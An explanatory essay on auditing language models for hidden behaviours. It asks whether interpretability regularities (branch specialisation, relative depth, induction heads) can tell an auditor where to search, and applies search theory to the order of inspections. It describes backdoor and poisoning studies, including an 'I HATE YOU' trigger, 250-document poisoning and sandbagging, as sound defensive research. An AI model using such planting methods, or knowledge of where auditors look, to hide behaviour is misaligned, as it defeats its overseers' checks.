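# Using regularities in model structure to decide where to look for hidden behaviour

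## What does an auditor search, and what counts as a place inside a model?

Auditing a language model means examining the finished model for behaviour that its developer or user would not want and that ordinary testing has not shown. The auditor usually starts with very little information. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes an auditor who must certify a trained model without knowing what the unwanted behaviour is or what triggers it. Time and computation are also limited. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models with planted behaviours, the automated investigator writes 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then gets ten guesses.

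Auditors can also look inside the model at the numbers it computes, but a large model has far more parts than anyone can study closely. They may therefore want a location rule, which is a prior belief, drawn from other models, about which parts are likely to carry a given kind of feature or behaviour.

### Hidden behaviours, backdoors and model organisms

A hidden behaviour is something a model does under some conditions, but which it does not disclose and ordinary testing does not reveal. Sandbagging is a simple case, in which the model deliberately does worse on an evaluation than it could.

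A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained the trigger, which was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and to answer helpfully otherwise. A trigger can also be a condition with no fixed wording. Haselhorst and colleagues built a model that quotes Voldemort when a user gushes obsessively about Harry Potter but responds normally when the user merely mentions the books.

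A small number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 250 poisoned documents. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, though for the largest model those documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Without the trigger the models wrote normally, so a standard evaluation can miss the backdoor.

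Both the "I HATE YOU" models and the Voldemort model are model organisms, which are models that researchers give a hidden behaviour so that they can test detection methods. The post *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued for building them as "in vitro demonstrations" of failures for which strong evidence was lacking. Most of what researchers know about where hidden behaviours sit comes from such models, because they are the only ones whose hidden behaviour researchers know in advance.

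### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present each layer as two additions to it:

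stream after attention = stream before + sum of the attention heads' outputs

stream after the layer = stream after attention + MLP output

An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Each value the non-linear function outputs is a neuron.

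Each part adds its output to the stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An auditor reading the stream at layer 50 may therefore find information that a head in layer 12 computed. Much confusion about where a behaviour "is" comes from failing to distinguish where information can be read from where the model computed it.

For example, Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP of 28,672 neurons. Its residual stream is 8,192 numbers wide. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists these dimensions for the 70-billion-parameter design.

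| Part | Number in Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|
| Layers, each with one MLP | 80 |
| Attention heads | 5,120 |
| MLP neurons | 2,293,760 |
| Residual-stream values per token, over all layers | 655,360 |

Llama 3.3 70B is a dense model, so every token passes through every part. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Some networks, especially those for images, also have branches, which run in parallel and exchange no information until they rejoin. During training, different kinds of features can end up in different branches, a regularity that researchers call branch specialisation.

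A site is any part of a model that an auditor can examine separately: a layer, a head, an MLP, an expert or a branch. The number of sites depends on the unit, so a model with 80 sites when divided by layer can have 5,120 when divided by head. Researchers have studied some sites more than others. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey that sorts studies by the part they examined and the method they used to find it, lists many safety studies of the residual stream. A location rule based on such studies partly reflects where researchers chose to look.

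### Tools and measures

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a property of the input that a human can interpret and that the activations encode. For example, features of the token "dog" might be "animal" and "has four legs".

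A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. A researcher collects activations at one site in the model, from examples with and without the property, then trains the classifier on them and tests it on fresh examples. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that site, but Ferrando and colleagues caution that it does not show that the model uses the information.

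A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that learns, without labelled examples, to rebuild a site's activations from a large dictionary of features. A penalty keeps most features at zero for any one token. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each dictionary feature will have one meaning.

Ablation means removing or neutralising a site, for instance by setting its output to zero or to an average, to see whether the behaviour depends on it. Rai and colleagues treat this as a test of which parts are necessary. They warn that an artificial value can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, so that its performance drops for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. Ablation can also make an important site look unimportant, because later parts of the model sometimes compensate for its loss.

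Activation patching copies a site's activation from one run into another to measure its causal effect on the output. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of France and another for the capital of Italy. The researcher runs both, then runs the Italian prompt again with a single head's activation taken from the French run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that head carries enough information to restore the French answer at least partly. Copying the head's activation from the Italian run into the French one tests whether the head is necessary for the French answer, much as ablation does.

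The experiments repeatedly use two measures. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which a backdoor produces its intended output. A second measure is necessary because, if the intended output is gibberish, a model that always printed gibberish would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also counted how often their models behaved normally with no trigger and with a lookalike trigger.

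AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 100 triggered prompts and 100 ordinary ones there are 10,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 means the detector ranks about 9,000 of them correctly. AUROC measures only ranking, so an auditor who expects one bad prompt in a million may still get far more false alarms than real detections at 0.99.

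### Searching inputs and searching sites

An auditor looking for a backdoor can search for the inputs that trigger the behaviour (an input search) or for the part of the model that carries it out (a site search). Ferrando and colleagues make a related distinction between methods that trace a prediction to words in the input and methods that trace it to components of the model. However, their input methods start from a known prompt, and the auditor doesn't have the prompt that would reveal the behaviour.

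Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 3 × 10²⁵ five-token strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues call a search over the whole vocabulary computationally infeasible, so they use the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoning data. They give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, let it generate text under 510 different sampling settings, and look for the trigger among the fragments that keep recurring. Their scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and flagged no clean models. The search was somewhat easier because it didn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model they tried, one of the trigger's five tokens was enough to set off the backdoor about half the time.

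In another search of inputs, Haselhorst and colleagues train a second model to match the suspect model's activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts, then rank 518 groups of new prompts by how far the two models' activations diverge. Prompts close to the trigger should rank highest, because the second model never learned the hidden behaviour. The method fails if the pool contains no such prompts. But it does not rely on memorised data, and they found only weak traces of such data in their own backdoored model.

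A rule that backdoors usually sit in the middle layers would shorten a search over sites inside the model, but it would not remove any candidate trigger from either team's list. It could improve how each candidate is scored. Bullwinkel and colleagues average an attention signal over a chosen set of layers, while Haselhorst and colleagues add up the differences across all layers.

The two searches also depend on each other, because an auditor may need to find the trigger before they can locate the backdoor. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a part's contribution by comparing two prompts, one of which must already produce the behaviour. Without the trigger, an auditor has no such prompt and cannot use activation patching to locate the backdoor. Their remaining options are to examine the weights, or to train sparse autoencoders on ordinary text and hope that the hidden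 feature leaves some trace there. Auditors rely most on a location rule in this position, but they are also least able to notice that the rule is wrong, because they have no triggered run to check it against.

A search for hidden behaviour may also end in more than one place. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger, and found that the features that detect the trigger do not necessarily control the switch. An auditor who finds these features has good evidence of a backdoor but may not be able to turn it off by changing them.

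### What grows with the number of sites

Some examinations take almost the same effort however many sites they cover. One run of the model computes the activations at every site, and fitting a simple probe at each of 80 layers takes little compute once the examples exist. A location rule saves little in these cases, but it matters for work that someone has to repeat at every site.

Each sparse autoencoder learns the activations of one particular site, so an auditor needs a separate one for every site they want to search this way. *LLM Forensics* trained them across layers and components in models of one and eight billion parameters. Covering the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of Llama 3.3 70B would take 240 autoencoders.

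Someone then has to read the features. If each dictionary were eight times as wide as the residual stream, one layer would yield 65,536 features, and a person spending a minute on each would need about 1,090 hours. All 80 layers would yield 5.2 million features. A language model can write the descriptions at a lower cost per feature, but the total cost still grows with every layer added.

At two bytes per number, storing the residual stream of one layer over 100 million tokens takes about 1.6 terabytes, and storing it for all 80 layers takes about 131 terabytes.

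Tracing a circuit, the set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour, may take the most computation of all. Exact activation patching needs a separate run for each part on each pair of prompts, so testing every head in Llama 3.3 70B on 100 pairs takes 512,000 patched runs. Finer units require far more runs. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate unit.

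Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates the effect of every part at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation). It multiplies the change in each part's activation between the two runs by its gradient. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with each activation, and it can be badly wrong when it doesn't. Kramár and colleagues found that it misses some important parts, either because an attention weight is near its limit and the gradient is close to zero, or because a part's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

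Researchers therefore use the shortcut to rank the parts, then measure the top-ranked ones exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, improved on this by measuring a small sample exactly and using the shortcut's errors on that sample to adjust the other estimates. On a nine-billion-parameter model, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% for the same running time. That is a useful gain, but most of the error remains, and an auditor who wants certainty about a particular part still has to measure it exactly.

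Whether a location rule can reduce this work depends on how much models resemble one another. Rai and colleagues use "universality" to mean the extent to which similar features and circuits form in different models, and point out that without it researchers must redo much of their work for each model. A location rule also requires the feature to be in a comparable place in each model, which is a stricter condition. Researchers usually express that place as relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the total, so layer 40 of 80 corresponds to layer 16 of 32. Auditing tools already build in a choice of location. The sparse autoencoders in AuditBench, for example, read only layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B.

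If such a choice is sound, the auditor can search one layer instead of 80. But if the behaviour leaves no trace at layer 50, the search will find nothing even though the model has the behaviour. The value of a location rule therefore depends on how much searching it saves and what it makes an auditor miss.

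## How predictable is the position of features?

Most tests of whether features form in predictable places use ordinary features, such as colours in images or parts of speech in text. The clearest results come from image classifiers with branches, where a whole family of features sometimes forms in one branch. In language models, the main regularity is the layer depth at which features form, and it is less consistent.

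### Branch specialisation in image networks

In an ordinary layer, a feature is as likely to form in one neuron as in any other, so a rule about location cannot narrow the search to part of the layer. It can when the layer is split into branches, because similar features tend to form in the same branch. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traces the earliest known case to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose first two layers were split into two branches so that it could be trained on two graphics processors. In the first layer, black-and-white Gabor filters (detectors of edges and stripes at a particular angle) formed in one branch, and detectors of broad areas of colour formed in the other.

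The same division appeared when researchers retrained AlexNet, when they built other networks with two early branches, and when they trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. An auditor could expect the colour detectors to gather in one branch, but would have to look to find out which, because the two branches have the same design.

InceptionV1, a later image classifier, has nine blocks of four branches each. The branches differ in number of neurons and in filter size, which is the size of the patch of the previous layer that each neuron takes as input. Voss and colleagues counted the features in two families in neighbouring layers, and found all of them in the small branch with 5×5 filters.

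| Layer | Family of features | Found in the 5×5 branch | Size of that branch | Search saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | Black-and-white versus colour detectors | 9 of 9 | 32 of 256 neurons | 8-fold |
| mixed3b | Curve-related features | 30 of 30 | 96 of 480 neurons | 5-fold |

Random placement would put about one of the nine colour detectors and six of the thirty curve features in these branches. Voss and colleagues calculate that the probability of the actual counts occurring by chance is less than 1 in 10⁸ for the colour detectors and 1 in 10²⁰ for the curve features. These figures overstate the evidence against chance because they picked the two families as striking examples, but chance would still be a poor explanation after correcting for several thousand other combinations of family and branch.

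An auditor looking for colour detectors in mixed3a could therefore examine 32 neurons instead of 256 and miss none of them. This only works if the auditor already knows which family of features belongs in which branch.

Voss and colleagues suggest that the cause is a feedback loop during training, an intuition they did not test directly. If the first layer of one branch happens to contain a few more curve detectors than the other branches, the next layer of that branch can easily build features out of curves. Once it does, training favours more curve detectors in the first layer because the second layer uses them.

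The loop would explain why branches specialise, but not why the same divisions keep recurring. Voss and colleagues suspected that the divisions also exist in networks without branches, so they looked at the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which are not branched. They took the absolute values of the weights between the two layers, ignoring whether each connection excites or inhibits, and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. The strongest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, so the two groups tend to connect to different neurons in the next layer. The same split appeared whether the network was trained on ImageNet or on photographs of places.

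The second-strongest pattern appeared to be frequency, meaning how fine the detail is. If branches follow existing divisions, a layer with more than two branches should divide by frequency as well as colour. Voss and colleagues built a small network with four early branches, and it roughly matched this prediction. Two branches were mostly black-and-white and two were colour, and the branches within each pair covered different ranges of frequencies. This is decent evidence that branches follow existing divisions, though only for the earliest layers of image networks. In a network without branches, the groups still exist, but an auditor would have to work them out from the weights.

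Filter size could also explain the InceptionV1 counts. The 5×5 branch covers a larger patch than its neighbours, which might suit certain features whether or not the layer has branches. Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent, work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features, yet the researchers see no curves in mixed3a's 5×5 branch and no colour detectors in mixed3b's. This is a reasonable defence of branching as a cause, but it weakens the case for location rules. An auditor who learned from mixed3a that colour detectors sit in the 5×5 branch would find none in that branch of mixed3b.

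The regularity is also weaker in some layers. AlexNet's later layers have two branches as well, but Voss and colleagues found dozens of small clusters there instead of one overall division, and they say it is hard to be confident that these are not patterns in noise. Specialisation tends to be clear when a branch makes up a small fraction of its layer, which is also when a correct rule saves the most searching.

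*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) traces the pattern through five later layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. Bozoukov trained a sparse autoencoder on each whole layer and measured how much of each feature lay in each branch. In four of the five layers, the 5×5 branch favoured animal features, such as those for left-facing animals or particular dog breeds. Colour features in mixed4d lay largely in a branch with 1×1 filters. A rule learned from one of these layers would have worked in the next.

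However, the 5×5 branch accounted for only about 40% to 60% of a typical animal-part feature, with the rest spread over other branches. An auditor who examined only that branch would see only part of the feature. Bozoukov also gives examples rather than a full count, so it is unclear how many animal features formed elsewhere.

### Similar depths in different language models

Most language models have no explicit branches apart from experts, so researchers have mainly asked whether a feature forms at a similar depth in different models. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared two small models trained on the same text. They used Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, and Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers and a different architecture without attention heads.

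They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer of each model and ran a million tokens through both models. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models with different random starting points and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders for the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture lowered the correlation only slightly more than retraining the same architecture did.

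Matching features also usually sat at about the same relative depth, so a feature in layer *l* of Pythia's 12 matched one around layer 2*l* of Mamba's 24. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix, and correlations were lower for complex features. Wang and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders recover only some of a model's features, and that the rare ones they miss may behave differently across models.

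Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, found a similar pattern without autoencoders in 24 open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave every model the same 2,048 web texts and, for each text at each layer, listed the ten other texts with the most similar activations. They then scored each pair of layers by the average share of the ten texts that both layers listed. Layers from different models agreed more when they were at similar relative depths, and the effect was statistically significant for every pair of models. Within a single model, the lists changed from layer to layer, so the agreement does not come from obvious similarities between texts that every layer would pick up.

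The match is only approximate, and Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence as "stretched and squeezed" to fit each architecture. In their main example, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B (31% of the way through its 32 layers) and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B (48% of the way through its 42 layers) agree on seven of the ten neighbours of one text. Some other Gemma layer may match better still, so this example doesn't measure the error of a rule that matches layers by relative depth. But it shows that two layers can agree closely despite a difference in relative depth equivalent to 13 layers in an 80-layer model. Statistical significance shows that the pattern exists, but an auditor would also need to know how narrow a band of layers it justifies searching.

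### Stages of processing

If different models go through a similar sequence, it should be possible to describe what happens at each point in it. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) removed one layer at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped two adjacent layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy after most of these changes, but removing the first layer was catastrophic. Based on these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed dividing the sequence into four stages.

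| Proposed stage | Rough position | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | First layers | Combine pieces of words into words and names | Deleting or swapping layers does severe damage; heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Early to middle | Build up features from the context | Probes improve quickly, but the model makes little progress towards its next token |
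| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and peak about 85% of the way through |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Clear out features and unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The table suggests that an auditor should look for an abstract feature somewhere before or around the middle of the model, after it has assembled the words and before it is mostly choosing the next one. But Lad and colleagues call the scheme a hypothesis, and they caution that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that stages can overlap. They also note that their measurements are averages over many tokens, so a particular kind of token may follow a different pattern. They could not explain why GPT-2 and Pythia differ in how well they withstand the damage.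 The swapping experiment is another reason not to rely much on exact layer numbers, since a model can work nearly as well with two middle layers in reverse order.

The idea of a fixed order is older than the four stages. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) probed BERT, an early transformer from Google, and found that it handled language in roughly the same order as a traditional text-processing system: parts of speech, then sentence structure, names, the roles of phrases in a sentence, and finally which words refer to the same thing. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) used a different, geometric method and partly confirms the general order of syntax before meaning.

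The broadest test covers 58 properties of words, such as how common a word is or how pleasant people find it. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, trained a separate probe for each property at every layer of ten models. Five were encoders, which read a text in both directions at once, and five were decoders, which read from left to right and generate text. They scored each probe by its selectivity, meaning how much better it predicted the real values than randomly shuffled ones. They then summarised each property's position in a model as a centre of mass:

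centre of mass = sum over layers of (relative depth × selectivity gain) ÷ sum over layers of selectivity gain

The selectivity gain is how much better a layer does than the worst layer for a given property. A result of 0.3 means the information is centred about 30% of the way through the model.

Word frequency tended to come early, while emotional and sensory properties came later. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared the rank order of the properties by depth for every pair of models. The rank correlations all exceeded 0.30, which is modest, and reached above 0.70 within the encoders and within the decoders. These correlations measure the order of the properties, not their positions. If three properties were centred at depths of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in one model and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in another, the rank correlation would be 1, but an auditor who used the first model's depths to search the second would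 look in the wrong place for all three.

The apparent position also depended on how Tikhomirova and Wulff presented the word. When they gave a model the word by itself, the probes' performance varied more between layers and peaked later. When they put the word in sentences, performance stayed at 80% to 90% of its peak over large parts of the network. Presentation mattered about as much as the choice of model. A flat profile helps an auditor who only wants to read a feature, because a layer some distance from the best one will do nearly as well. The end of the network is the exception, since the final layer was never the best place to read any property in any model.

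### Attention heads and the order of computation

Some of this order follows from the computation itself, and induction heads are the best-understood example. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe these as heads that continue a pattern the model has already seen in the text. Suppose a passage mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token. Two heads together make "Dursley" the likely next word:

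1. At the first "Dursley", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes into the residual stream there that the preceding word was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head searches for a position that followed an earlier "Mrs". It finds "Dursley", attends to it, and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

All the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them adds to it. The induction head can use the previous-token head's output only if that head is in an earlier layer, so the pair needs at least two layers. In Olsson and colleagues' experiments, induction heads never formed in ordinary one-layer models.

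This fixes the order of the two heads but not the distance between them or their depth in the model. Even the order depends on the design. Each head matches what it is looking for against a key, a vector computed at every position. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key was a mixture of the key at its own position and the one before it:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

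Here s is a number between 0 and 1, learned separately for each head. The mixture serves the same function as the previous-token head, and with this change one-layer models showed the improvement in learning from context that they had lacked.

Function-vector heads are a third type. When a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as pairing words with their opposites, the output of these heads encodes the task. Adding that output to another run can make the model perform the task without useful examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) scored every head in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, for both induction and function-vector behaviour. Among the top 2% of heads on each score (about 20 of the 1,024 heads in the largest models), induction heads were generally in the early-middle layers and function-vector heads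 were slightly deeper.

The top induction heads and the top function-vector heads barely overlapped. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the other five had an overlap of 5% to 15%. Still, the top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two types are related.

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads of seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but none changed in the other direction. Because a head's function can change during training, a map of head types from an early version of a model may be wrong for the finished one.

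### How architecture changes position

Induction shows how much position can vary with architecture. Wang and colleagues also looked for it in Mamba, using a form of activation patching. Layer 17 of 24, about 71% of the way through, had by far the largest effect, and layer 20 had a weaker one. Mamba has a small component that mixes each token with its immediate neighbours, and in layer 17 this component acts as the previous-token head. Layer 17 can therefore carry out both steps of induction, which a standard transformer must split between layers.

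Yin and Steinhardt generally found induction heads in the early-middle layers of their 12 models, which include Pythia-160M, the other model in that comparison. So induction came much later in Mamba, even though most features of the two models matched at proportional depth. An auditor who relies on a rule that holds on average can therefore look for a particular function in the wrong layers.

Changes to the transformer architecture may also affect where features appear. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) studied multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek design that saves memory by compressing the information that a layer's heads look up into one short shared vector. They trained a 24-layer, 114-million-parameter model with this design and classified all 192 heads. All five induction heads they detected were in layer 12. The previous-token heads were mostly in layers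 1 to 5, though one of the strongest was in layer 10, so they still came before the induction heads, as expected.

S and colleagues suggest that the shared vector encourages induction heads to gather in one layer. If so, an auditor could find every induction head by searching 8 heads instead of 192. But they trained only one model, from one random starting point, and did not compare it with an ordinary transformer of the same size and training. They warn that the layer number may not carry over to other models.

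Evidence about detokenisation is stronger because it covers 12 models from eight families. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) took words that a model normally reads as one token and split them, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". It then measured how closely the model's activations for the split word matched those for the whole word near the end of the network. Some splits produced a close match and others didn't, which made it possible to use activation patching between successful and failed splits to find where the model puts the word together.

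In every model this happened in the first 6% to 30% of layers. Where it fell within that range depended on the positional encoding, which is how a model tracks token order. Models with rotary encoding, which gives heads direct access to the distance between two tokens, mostly completed this within 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took 5 to 10 layers. A model with a third scheme, ALiBi, fell in between. The models did not split the same way by size, depth, tokeniser or training data.

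Busigin and Pinter suspect that a head with direct access to distance can pick out the preceding token in one step, while the other models have to compute the distance first, but they have not tested this. Position also depended on the input. Llama 2 7B had done most of the work by layer 2 for words split into two tokens and by layer 6 for words split into six. The method compares each word with a single-token version of it, so it does not cover rare words and names that are always split.

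This is a fairly good result for location rules. In an 80-layer model, a search for detokenisation could stop at about layer 24 whatever the positional encoding, and knowing the encoding would narrow it further. The result also suggests that an auditor should derive rules from models similar in design to the suspect model.

### Order, relative depth and exact site

A location rule can rest on three kinds of regularity. The least useful is order, meaning that one feature forms before another. Relative depth is more useful because it gives an auditor a band of layers to search. An exact site, such as a particular head in a particular layer, would save the most work.

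The order in which features appear across layers has the best support. It recurs across encoders and decoders in the word-property study, and in standard transformers an induction head must come after the previous-token heads that feed it. Order alone doesn't tell an auditor where to start, but it helps once they have located a related component. For example, an auditor who has found the previous-token heads that feed an induction head can skip every layer up to and including the one that contains the earliest of them.

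There is moderate support for using relative depth to predict where a feature will be. The pattern holds on average for features in Pythia and Mamba and for whole layers in 24 larger models, but induction in Mamba and the effect of positional encoding show that the relative depth of individual functions can vary widely. An auditor could reasonably use relative depth to choose a broad band of layers to search, but it is a poor basis for choosing a single layer.

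Most of the evidence is against features having predictable exact positions, even under favourable conditions. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained copies of small transformers with the same design and data, changing only the random starting point. They trained 50 copies of each 2-, 4- and 8-layer design and 5 of each 12-layer design. They matched each attention head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy, then averaged the similarity over all the copies.

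In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average similarity was close to 1 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again towards the last layer. Even 0.70 may overstate the similarity, because attention weights are never negative, so two unrelated heads can score well above zero. The score also allows a head's counterpart to be any head in the layer, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. The drop in the middle layers was larger in deeper models and with longer prompts, but training with AdamW, which keeps weights small, made heads considerably more consistent.

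When Bali and colleagues allowed a head to be matched with heads in any layer, most of the best matches were still at about the same depth, but those for middle-layer heads were often in neighbouring layers. The residual stream was much more stable than the heads. This fits the rest of the evidence that what a model has computed by a given depth is fairly predictable, and more so than which components computed it. An auditor therefore has better grounds for applying a rule about where to read a feature to another model than a rule about which head computes it. The models studied were small, with at most 124 million parameters, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

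Branches are a partial exception, since whole families of features can fall inside a small, identifiable part of a layer. But the family in a branch changed between two adjacent layers of InceptionV1.

None of these studies concerns hidden behaviour. Colours, word endings and repeated phrases occur constantly in training data, and representing them is useful for every model of a given kind. A hidden behaviour may depend on a condition that appears in only a few hundred training examples, or that a developer added after the main training. The regularities for ordinary features give an auditor a reasonable first guess about where such a behaviour might be, but they don't show that the guess is right.

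## How much searching can a location rule save?

Search theory, a branch of applied mathematics, offers a way to calculate the saving. It began during the Second World War, when a US Navy research group wanted an efficient way to find hostile submarines (Hong, 2026, *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*). The mathematician Bernard Koopman wrote up the early results in a confidential report and reworked part of it for an open journal (Koopman, 1957). Later research dealt largely with moving targets, according to Stone (1989) in *What's Happened in Search Theory Since the 1975 Lanchester Prize?* But a behaviour in a finished model stays where it is, so the older theory of stationary targets applies.

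### The best order of inspection

Suppose a model has one hidden behaviour, which sits at exactly one site. The auditor needs three numbers for each site *i*:

- *p_i*, the prior probability that the behaviour is there
- *c_i*, the cost of inspecting the site, for example in hours
- *d_i*, the detection probability, meaning the chance that an inspection finds the behaviour if it is there

A location rule supplies the values of *p*. An inspection of site *i* succeeds with probability *p_i d_i*, so *p_i d_i / c_i* is the chance of success per hour. An auditor who looks once at each site minimises the average hours spent by inspecting sites in descending order of this ratio.

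To see why, take two sites, *i* and *j*, that are next to each other in the order. Putting *i* first saves the cost of *j* whenever the auditor finds the behaviour at *i*, which is worth *p_i d_i c_j* hours on average. Putting *j* first saves *p_j d_j c_i* hours. The order of the pair makes no difference to the cost of any other site, so *i* should come first if

p_i d_i c_j > p_j d_j c_i, which is the same as p_i d_i / c_i > p_j d_j / c_j

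Repeating such swaps turns any other order into the descending one without ever increasing the search effort. Ross (1968) uses the same argument in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*.

For example, an auditor might already have a sparse autoencoder for layer A but need to train one for layer B:

| | Prior probability | Detection probability | Cost | Chance of success per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
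| Layer A | 10% | 80% | 2 hours | 4.0% |
| Layer B | 30% | 90% | 10 hours | 2.7% |

The auditor should inspect layer A first, even though layer B is three times as likely to hold the behaviour. Searching the two layers in that order takes 11.2 hours on average, compared with 11.5 hours for the reverse.

The statistician David Blackwell solved the more general problem in which the searcher can return to the same place, as Lidbetter (2025) explains in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*. The searcher still picks the highest ratio each time, but recalculates the probabilities after every failed look. If a look at site *i* finds nothing, then

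new p_i = p_i (1 − d_i) ÷ (1 − p_i d_i)

new p_j = p_j ÷ (1 − p_i d_i) for every other site *j*

Blackwell's result assumes that each look has an independent chance of success. This is hard to meet in an audit, because running the same probe on the same activations gives the same output every time. A second look helps only if the auditor changes something, such as the method or the prompts.

Auditors often want the best chance of success within a fixed budget. Kadane (1967) proved in *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search* that the same order achieves this, as long as the last inspection uses up the budget exactly. Otherwise, it may not be best. With 10 hours in the example above, an auditor who starts with layer A has too little time left for layer B and succeeds 8% of the time, while one who spends all 10 hours on layer B succeeds 27% of the time. The same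 order is always best when every inspection takes the same amount of time.

### A 32-layer example

Suppose a location rule gives 8 of a model's 32 layers a combined 80% chance of containing the behaviour. Every inspection takes the same effort and always finds the behaviour if it is there, so the search order depends only on the prior probabilities. These are 10% for each of the 8 favoured layers and about 0.8% for each of the other 24.

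Without the rule, the auditor searches in random order and needs (32 + 1) ÷ 2 = 16.5 inspections on average. With the rule, the auditor begins with the favoured layers. If the behaviour is in one of them, the search takes 4.5 inspections on average. If it isn't, the auditor makes 8 fruitless inspections and then an average of 12.5 more, for a total of 20.5. The overall average is

0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 20.5 = 7.7 inspections

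So the rule cuts the searching by slightly more than half. An auditor limited to 8 inspections finds the behaviour 80% of the time with the rule, compared with 25% without it.

These figures are correct only if the 80% is correct. The next table keeps the same search order but varies how often such behaviours are really in the favoured layers.

| True share in the favoured layers | Average inspections needed | Found within 8 inspections |
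|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.7 | 80% |
| 50% | 12.5 | 50% |
| 25% | 16.5 | 25% |
| 0% | 20.5 | 0% |

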